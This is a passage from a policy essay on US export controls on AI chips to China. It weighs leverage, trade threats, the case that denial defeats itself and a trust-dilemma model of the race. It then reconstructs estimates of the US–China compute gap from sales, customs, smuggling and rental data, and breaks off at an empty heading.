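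*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) divides American thinking about AI exports into three strategies. Supporters of control would keep the most advanced technology within a small group of allies. They tend to expect dramatic breakthroughs within a few years, which would make even a short delay for rivals valuable. Supporters of diffusion would export quickly and widely. They tend to compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change economies and armies, and so think that being the world's main supplier matters more than being first. Under the third strategy, leverage, Washington would negotiate terms country by country and ask for something in return each time.

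In return for access to compute, some researchers would have the United States ask only for AI safety and security measures, such as reporting accidents, protecting model weights from theft and checking who rents large amounts of compute. Others would have it ask for almost anything it wants, including votes at the United Nations, an end to joint military exercises with China or the removal of Huawei equipment. G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates, reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei technology before its deal with Microsoft.

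Winter-Levy also warns that if American officials overrate their chips, they will lose deals and push countries towards China, and if they underrate them, they will give away a strategic technology for very little. Negotiations take time, and Emirati sources told him that Beijing had cited the delays as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner. Setting a different quota for each country also shows each government how far Washington trusts it.

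His leverage is over countries such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and it would be harder to use on China. The Gulf states cannot make advanced chips or easily get them from China, which has had few to spare for export. China has its own chipmakers and can retaliate by restricting rare earths. The concessions also differ, because an inspector can see whether a company has removed its Huawei equipment but would find it much harder to confirm that a country had slowed its AI research.

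Winter-Levy's account nevertheless shows a disagreement about timing that also matters for China. People who want to trade access want to do it soon, because they expect American leverage to shrink as Chinese chip production grows. Supporters of denial want to wait, because they expect the American position to improve. Which side is right about the next few years depends mostly on how fast Chinese chipmakers advance.

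Trading access also depends on which goods China would accept in return for concessions. After the H20 reversal, Beijing reportedly pressed for looser controls on the memory chips that go into AI processors, according to Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* (2025). Tech Trenches reports that it was still seeking this, along with looser controls generally, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. China also relies on foreign lithography. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV equipment, in each of 2024 and 2025, and that at this rate it could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade. So the goods that would win the largest concessions from Beijing are probably those that would help it stop needing American chips, and Washington could trade them only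 once.

### Threatening to throttle supply

Simon Goldstein and Salib offer the most direct proposal for using trade to get an agreement on AI. They think China will not accept permanent second place, so an agreement cannot give the United States lasting superiority. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to restrict trade to bring about a deal in which both sides accept restraint.

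This approach offers China more than Amodei's does. Supporters of denial rely almost entirely on making the race less attractive to Beijing, but Washington can also make a deal more attractive. If the deal does not require China to accept permanent inferiority, a smaller threat might be enough to get Beijing to agree.

Several arrangements could meet that condition. Both countries might accept the same ceiling on the capability of their most advanced models, so that China could catch up to the ceiling while the United States waited. Or China's access to compute might rise on a fixed timetable for as long as it complied with the agreement. The timetable has a practical advantage over a one-off sale or a permanent ban, because China would risk losing future supply if it cheated.

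By signing a deal, the United States would give up a lead it has spent years trying to protect. That makes sense to people who think the main danger is a race neither country can control, but those who mainly fear that China will win would see little reason to sign, even if Beijing were willing.

Beijing may not be willing either. On the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, says that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A deal that binds both countries partly addresses that complaint, but a threat against China alone would probably revive it. An episode of Sinocism's *Sharp China* podcast, released before Goldstein and Salib's article, calls Amodei's plan for forcing Chinese compliance misguided and a pacing agreement doubtful.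 Much of that doubt would also apply to any plan that starts with a threat.

China can also restrict trade. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, says Washington has to "tread carefully" because Beijing can restrict rare earths and American data centres use many Chinese components. If both countries restrict trade, AI could slow in both without an agreement, though some supporters of pacing might accept that outcome.

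The November 2026 rule left the United States with less to threaten. Issued about six weeks after Goldstein and Salib's article, it began to close the rental trade, the one large supply of American compute that China was still using and that Washington could have cut off quickly. Washington announced no Chinese concession in exchange. The Commerce Department can still approve rentals case by case, so it could offer to restore them as part of a deal. But it would be promising to supply a rival that has already started to adjust, and the threat has lost some of its force.

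### Whether security controls should be negotiable

Many supporters of the controls object to bargaining over them at all. In a speech reported in Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024), Sullivan said it made no sense to sell advanced technology to countries that could use it to gain a military advantage over the United States. By that reasoning, no tariff cut or soybean order can justify selling a chip, because the deal doesn't make the chip any less useful to the Chinese military. When Trump approved sales of the H200, Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts."

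Gregory Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, senior Democrats on the House committees on foreign affairs and China, made the same complaint about the H20. In a letter quoted in California Insider's *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*, they warned that mixing security policy with trade policy would endanger the controls that the United States runs jointly with other countries. This is a serious practical concern because the Dutch and Japanese governments have asked their own companies to give up sales in China for security, and they may wonder why they should if Washington is using its controls to get a better trade deal. Bonnie Jenkins's *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) similarly argues that the controls exist to protect strategic advantages, even when that means losing business.

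The objection is strongest when the concession is unrelated to the danger, and weaker against Goldstein and Salib, who want to trade for limits on AI itself. If China verifiably gave up a dangerous line of development in return for some older chips, American security might well improve. Sullivan's principle would need an exception for such deals, which the administration has not yet tried to make. It has mostly taken money, and neither the 15% on the H20 nor the 25% on the H200 required Beijing to concede anything. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, in Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*, describes the policy as auctioning access to the highest bidder. The Carnegie analysis found no sign that Trump got anything from China for the H200, and noted that he had won a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering any chips.

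Trading away one control may also lead Beijing to treat the rest as bluffs. In June 2025 an investor article, *US Holds Firm on Advanced Chip Export Curbs to China* (2025), took Lutnick's remarks to mean that the chip controls were not negotiable. A month later the administration reversed the H20 ban. RANE predicted that this would embolden Beijing to ask for more, and the reported request for memory chips fits that prediction. When the remote-access rule appeared, ChinaTalk's guests were already discussing whether Beijing would count on persuading Trump to loosen the controls again.

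The reversals weaken the case for supplying China too. A Chinese company planning a data centre in 2025 could not count on any American decision lasting, so buying from Huawei was a sensible precaution even if its chips were worse. Buyers become dependent only if they trust the supply, and throttling puts pressure on them only if they believe the United States would both carry out its threat and keep its promise to lift the restrictions.

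Congress could make part of the policy more predictable. Beijing would find the AI Overwatch Act's bar on Blackwell-class chips harder to dismiss than another presidential decision. But while the bar lasted, the president could not offer those chips in exchange for a pacing deal.

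## The case that denial defeats itself

Other critics of denial think it weakens the position it is supposed to protect. They usually combine four claims: that denial speeds up China's own chip industry, that it pushes Chinese developers towards efficient algorithms and open models, that it invites retaliation, and that it convinces Beijing that talks on AI safety are a way of holding China down. These claims need different evidence and damage different parts of the case for denial. Faster Chinese chipmaking would shrink the compute gap, while better algorithms would make the gap matter less. Retaliation would harm the country imposing the policy but might not stop the policy from working. Chinese distrust could ruin the final bargain even if denial had preserved the lead.

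### A protected market for Chinese chipmakers

The effect on China's chip industry is clearest in chipmaking tools. A Chinese plant that can order a proven American machine has little reason to try a local one. When it can no longer order the American machine, local toolmakers gain customers, money and practice. Paul Triolo, who leads on technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that this has already happened and that Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China too. He adds that the October 2022 rules counted logic chips as advanced from the 16/14-nanometre class onwards, when the leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5. A broader restriction reserves a bigger market for Chinese suppliers.

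Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, so the controls may not have caused the growth that followed them. A fair test would compare the products that Washington cut off with those that Chinese plants could still import freely. If Chinese suppliers gained market share just as quickly in both groups, the claim that the controls caused their growth would be wrong.

Defenders of denial reply that the acceleration, even if real, will come too late to matter. Amodei expects his measures to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), and he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically in those years. But The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also by Triolo (2025), says some supporters of the controls concede that a clear advantage could take a decade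 to appear.

In Rhodium Group's projections for 2030, tight controls leave the United States further ahead than regulated renting does at any given rate of Chinese chip production. But if tight controls cause China's chip production to grow fast instead of slowly, the compute ratio is 5 to 1, the same as under regulated renting with slow growth. Denial would then have gained the United States nothing by 2030, though the country might have been further ahead in the years before.

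### Doing more with fewer chips

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to algorithmic improvements, namely better memory management and the use of synthetic data (training text produced by other models), and concludes that Washington is concentrating too much on hardware. The paper also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. It recommends adding other restrictions, including checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud, so it mainly objects to relying on chip controls alone.

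*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers do. It counts forks, the copies that programmers make of a public software project to work on it themselves. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese language-model projects gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week each, or about one for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 for American projects. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards compressing models and running them efficiently.

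The timing fits the claim but does not prove it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and programmers everywhere became more interested in language models. China was already promoting open-source software, and a little-known company has good commercial reasons to give its models away. If Chinese laboratories kept economising and publishing after they had plenty of chips, or if unrestricted companies with similar budgets did the same, scarcity would not be the explanation.

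Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the defenders' reply in May 2025, saying that DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had as much compute as it liked. Efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips, at least once the inventors publish them. Defenders have a weaker answer on open models. Anyone can download and keep an open model, so if the controls did encourage Chinese companies to publish theirs, the controls made advanced AI harder for any government to restrict later.

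### Retaliation

Triolo argues that American controls drove China to build its own licensing system for rare earths and other critical minerals, whose rules on end use and foreign companies mirror the American ones. American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, and he doubts that China will ever license these for American military use. Controls meant to hold back China's armed forces could therefore hamper America's.

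It is hard to tell how much of this is a response to the chip controls. China introduced its main rare-earth licensing rules in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The threat China's commerce ministry made on 17 November 2026 is better evidence because it concerned only chips. 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) prints the Chinese statement in full. The ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, asked for a return to consultation, and promised countermeasures if the United States went ahead with the remote-access rule. If the rule stays in force and Beijing does nothing, the claim about retaliation will look weaker. It would look weaker still if Chinese restrictions regularly followed tariffs but never chip rules.

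Supporters can answer that retaliation is a harm to weigh against the benefits, and that dropping controls under threat would encourage more threats. They can also say that the United States should find other mineral suppliers whatever it does about chips. Triolo expects that to take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars, so American industry would be exposed to retaliation during much of the period in which denial is supposed to bring benefits.

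### The security dilemma

Two governments can get into this position without either wanting a fight. In a security dilemma, one state's effort to protect itself looks to another like an attempt at domination. The other responds, and both end up less safe. Washington withholds chips because it fears what China's army might do with them. Beijing sees a foreign power deciding how far Chinese industry may advance, so it builds its own chips and tightens its control of minerals. Washington then takes both as proof that it was right to worry.

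The problem is worse when nobody can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. AI chips do civilian and military work equally well, so a ban that keeps them from an army also keeps them from the rest of the economy. American supporters of the controls have also sometimes described aims that go beyond defense. In 2024 Amodei wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition. Officials in Beijing could reasonably read that as a plan for domination.

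Chinese officials have similar fears about American AI. The day after Amodei's September 2026 essay, China's state security chief, Chen Yixin, published one of his own. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure, and accused "certain nations" of using their advantage to hold back innovation elsewhere.

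A security dilemma assumes that both governments mainly want to be safe. If China would use superior AI to coerce other countries regardless of what Washington did, there would be no misunderstanding to clear up, and selling it chips as reassurance would be a mistake. Much of the disagreement over denial depends on how people judge China's intentions, which data on chips can't settle.

### How Beijing sees the controls

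Chinese officials present the controls as an attack on their country's right to develop. In May 2025 the commerce ministry told the United States that "Tripping others won't make you run faster", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The same week, the foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security and abusing export controls. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) records almost the same accusation about the remote-access rule 18 months later. Because officials reuse these phrases, they are weak evidence of how much a particular rule alarms Beijing.

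The Chinese foreign ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023) calls for all countries to have equal rights, opportunities and rules in developing and governing AI. An agreement that depended on a lasting American lead would violate that principle even if its terms were mild.

This helps explain the reaction to Amodei's proposal to slow AI down. China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that an editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, claimed the proposal's real purpose was to shut China out of that governance, and warned that this would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, thought Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's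 cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. The two aims don't strictly contradict each other, because the lead is supposed to make China cooperate, but Xiang's reaction is a reasonable guide to how the plan sounds to the people who would have to agree to it.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by the Associated Press, asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while the United States was restricting China's compute. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai's Fudan University, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. On that view, Beijing will judge American statements about safety partly by what Washington does about exports.

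The Cairo Review essay takes this argument too far when it says that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to do so. The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, 19 months after the first controls, and in May 2026, with the controls still in place, they agreed to start a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the defenders' reply when he said China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead.

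Yet the protocol that Bessent described was meant to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and neither government has to give up anything in the AI race to do that. The controls have not stopped Beijing from talking, so critics can claim only that they make it refuse limits on its own best models. China would refute that claim if it accepted such limits while the controls remained. It would also count against the claim if Washington lifted the controls and Beijing still refused, because something else would have been the obstacle. Until one of these happens, Chinese statements are weak evidence, since Beijing wants the controls lifted and so has reason to call them an obstacle to cooperation.

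### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, are also reasons not to race. In their view, anyone who wants to win this race must believe that the first country to build such a system will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman examine what follows from these beliefs without defending them.

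If the beliefs are true, a rival has good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. The same beliefs make losing control more likely, because superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for other countries to keep up, and that would leave little time to work out how to control it. Whoever ran the system would also have the same advantage over people at home as over foreign armies, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

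Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only for fear that it won't. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. With these payoffs, an agreement could hold even if verification were far from perfect.

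Most of this depends on the low value they give to winning alone. If that value is *w* and the other numbers stay the same, the required confidence is 1/(11 − *w*).

| Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

Someone who expects the United States to control superintelligence and remain a democracy would choose a value for winning near the bottom of the table, where trust does not help. Katzke and Futerman have shown that the beliefs that motivate a race make it more dangerous, but whether the race is too dangerous depends on numbers nobody knows.

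Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only indirectly to chip controls. They say that preserving a general technological lead is different from racing to superintelligence, and Amodei wants to use the lead to slow down. But China cannot be sure that the United States would use its lead to be cautious, since people in Washington cannot say how large a lead would be enough. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival would feel no need to attack if it thought it could still win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety. Denial is meant to create that time, but if it succeeds, it will also make China more afraid.

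A frightened China might take more risks with its own AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that when governments drop safety rules to keep up with each other, they all end up less secure. His subject is deregulation, not denial. A large American lead might relieve the pressure on American regulators to drop safety rules, as supporters of denial could argue, but it would not relieve the pressure on Chinese regulators, whose country would have further to catch up.

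Denial may also weaken verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to detect because it would need enormous data centres. Checking the chips inside them is harder, and Triolo notes that the controls made American companies withdraw their staff from Chinese chip plants, so those companies now know much less about what the plants can make.

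## How large the compute gap is and how it is measured

Published estimates put American compute at about 5 to 16 times China's. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things, and partly because analysts disagree about how many chips exist. There is no public register of AI chips, so analysts reconstruct every figure from company accounts, trade records, court cases and satellite photographs.

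### From chip sales to a national total

Most recent estimates rely on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Its count starts with the companies that sell chips, because there are few of them and most publish accounts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the method. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI splits reported revenue among the chip models on sale each quarter, then divides each share by an estimated price to get the number of chips. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon's, it works from two large data centres that probably hold about half of all units of Amazon's main chip. Huawei publishes little, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' counts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at about 20 million H100-equivalents sold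 worldwide by the end of 2025.

Epoch totals the computing power of different chips by converting each to a number of H100s, based on the maximum 8-bit calculations it can do per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, applies the same conversion to China's chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, counts as about 0.3 of an H100, Huawei's 910C as about 0.8, and Nvidia's newer B200 as 2.5.

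Dividing the total among countries is harder. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a dataset that combines customs records with domestic production to trace where chips ended up. Another uses company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates to identify who bought them.

Customs records can reveal some smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A count based on Chinese import records would therefore include some smuggled chips but miss those that entered China undeclared.

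Chips made in China add about 900,000 H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's count, of which Huawei accounts for 700,000. TSMC made many of the processors inside Huawei's chips, so "made in China" is a loose description. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million of these processors through a proxy company, enough to match roughly a million H100s. This may explain part of the disagreement over Huawei's output in 2025. You et al. suggest that the Commerce Department's low figure of 200,000 chips may cover only those made entirely within China's supply chain.

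Epoch's sales total and ChinaTalk's count both include chips that have failed or gone out of use. This matters little for the world total, because the stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. China's stock is older and includes about 217,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally before the October 2023 rules took effect. If all of those had stopped working, China's total at the end of 2025, about 1.9 million by the calculation below, would fall by 12%.

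Installation delays matter more. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take six. Dividing the chips China has acquired by the chips the world is running would make China's share look too large.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

H100-equivalents are based on a chip's peak speed, which is a better guide to training than to inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, each with 15% of an H100's processing power, so they count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving users. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's estimated stock would be almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents larger, a difference of about twice the middle estimate of all the compute smuggled into the country.

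Rating chips by inference would raise the American figure too. Epoch's index of inference capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The Russian trade article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) attributes most of the difference to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the peak compute.

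Chinese companies can get Blackwells only by smuggling or renting them, so this correction favours the United States. It is probably larger than the correction for the H20, because Blackwells make up half the world's stock. The index is still rough. When Epoch checked it against a real model (Kimi K3), a Blackwell system delivered only about half the predicted output.

### Estimating what smugglers brought in

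Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale inside China.

The first method starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of them. Prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch discounts the total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes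 that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the trade, though the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It bases this on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody knows the rate for chips. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The number of dealers is fairly well known, since the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 in 2024 and the New York Times nearly 100. The number of chips each dealer sells is much less certain and could be 200 or 12,000. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

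The two methods roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring because they use mostly different evidence. Their agreement with earlier estimates is less reassuring. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated about 450,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the three estimates are not independent. They are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of the Supermicro case.

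### Location, owner and user

A single chip can count towards three different countries. The chips in Oracle's data centre in Batam, Indonesia, are Indonesian by location, American by owner and probably Chinese by user.

China's share of the world's AI compute is smallest when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to the data on 30 April 2026, so the database now shows a higher share for the same date.

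Counting chips by user adds those that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated these at about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than legal purchases, smuggling or domestic production each supplied. Including them, it estimated that China had the use of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world's stock. A separate ChinaTalk estimate of the total, based on the compute that Chinese models would need, was almost the same. Both totals were very uncertain, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the first.

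The amount of compute China rents is the least certain part because cloud companies do not disclose their customers. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents held by US-headquartered cloud companies and accounts for what American laboratories rent. It puts Chinese use between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is a limit on what is possible, not a forecast.

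By November ChinaTalk had a new model, and its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the rented chips amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of China's supply. ChinaTalk had estimated a third or more in April, and two-fifths in its first article on the rental rule. The newer article also reports that data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and in Batam, probably with Chinese tenants, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten months of 2026. If so, the rented total at the start of the year was nearer 500,000 than 1 million, and China's share by user was about 12%.

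The number of rented chips may understate their importance, because they are newer than most of the chips in China and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk therefore counts them as a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could train on distant machines at all. Since then Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand for five to seven years.

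The American figure also depends on whether one counts owners or users. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, but they rent much of it to others and use some for things like choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the leading American-owned developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of all the chips sold. OpenAI alone used 1.7 million, nearly as many as there were in all of China.

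### Working out China's share

Epoch says the smuggling estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, or a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide.

The one-third fraction holds only for the middle estimate of smuggled chips, because changing that estimate does not change how many chips China bought legally or made. According to Epoch AI, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of allegedly diverted chips would equal about a quarter of the legal and domestic supply, which implies a supply of about 1.2 million. Adding ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips gives nearly the same number.

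Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports Epoch's yearly estimates from the customs data, which put the United States' share of new compute at 60% to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024 and about 72% in 2025. About two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was added that year, so the United States had roughly 69% of the total, or 13.7 million.

| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Smuggled part of the total | China's share of the world | Compute ratio |
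|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% | 9 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 9% | 7 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 14% | 5 to 1 |

The smuggling estimate and the world total both run to the end of 2025. The world total already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold each of them before it was smuggled. If another 100,000 were found in China, China's count would rise, the count elsewhere would fall by the same number, and the world total would stay at 20 million.

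Epoch's total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, but not those from smaller Chinese chipmakers, which ChinaTalk counts as about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to both China's total and the world's would raise China's share in the middle row from 9% to 10%.

An official Chinese figure provides a rough check. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, pointed out by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit calculations, which would be close to the figures in the first two rows, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones.

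Mixing dates would distort China's share more than any of these corrections would change it. If 1.2 million rented chips were a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, the whole supply was about 6 million. The world's stock had also kept growing, and at the 2.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch measured up to the middle of 2026, it would have reached about 44 million by November, so China's share by user was still about 14%. Dividing the same 6 million by the world's stock at the end of 2025 would give 30%.

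### Why the published ratios disagree

Most of the well-known figures are compatible once it is clear what each one covers.

| Source | Date of the data | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs data | 2022 to June 2026 | Chips by the country they ended up in, including Chinese-made ones | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Chips by buyer, without smuggled or rented ones | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 13 to 1 |
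| RAND | Early 2025 | Total capacity for all uses | 77% | 12% | 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Known clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones | Not given | 14% | At most 6 to 1 |

Epoch's customs estimate, published in October 2026, is the best available measure of where the chips are. But it adds up four and a half years of deliveries, and the United States' share of recent deliveries is higher than its share of the total. In the first half of 2026, it received 78% of the new compute. Chip counts also overstate China's share of computing power, since China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power.

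RAND also writes that the United States has "roughly 10 times" China's capacity, although its own percentages give a ratio of 6.4. The larger number falls within the range of 9 to 12 that Phillips-Robins and Tan used for their export proposal, but the end-2025 figures support a ratio that high only if smuggling was near the bottom of Epoch's range.

Epoch's cluster database is the weakest source for estimating a country's share of computing power. Epoch itself cautions that the database covers only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, as Tech Jack Solutions notes. Coverage may also differ between countries, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the database's Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is available. China's 15% is therefore a share of only the clusters that researchers found, and it would rise with better coverage of China or fall with better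 coverage of the United States.

The 16-fold figure, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is narrower than any of these. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports it as an advantage in training compute. The United States could have 7 times as much compute in total and 16 times as much for training if American companies used about twice as large a fraction of their compute for training as Chinese companies do, or if many of China's chips were unsuitable for training. Both explanations are plausible, given how many H20s China bought. Quoting 16 to 1 as the overall gap would therefore overstate it by roughly a factor of two.

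Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's share of compute at about 11%, measured in gigawatts of electrical power. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, so China's share looks larger in gigawatts than in processing power.

### The largest single site

Epoch uses Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to illustrate China's position. The site also provides a check on CSIS's point about the number of chips in one place. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This gap of about 14 to 1 is twice the gap in national totals.

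Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* explains how analysts can estimate the site's computing power without entering it. They measure the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the chips can draw. Blurred colours over the cooling fans show that the fans are turning and the building is in use. The analysts then combine the electricity estimate with company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips.

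The chips at Horinger draw about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres had 1.1 kilowatts of power capacity per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, 41,000 in May, and 81,000 in August, when another building opened. Epoch expects 104,000 by the end of December and 141,000 in early 2028.

Chinese companies may use larger sites abroad. According to ChinaTalk, three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. These three sites and Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so at least one of the three must have more than 200,000, nearly three times as many as Horinger. Colossus 2 is about 14 times as large as Horinger but only about 5 times as large as that Johor site, although a single Chinese company may not have all of the site's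 compute.

### Projections under looser and tighter rules

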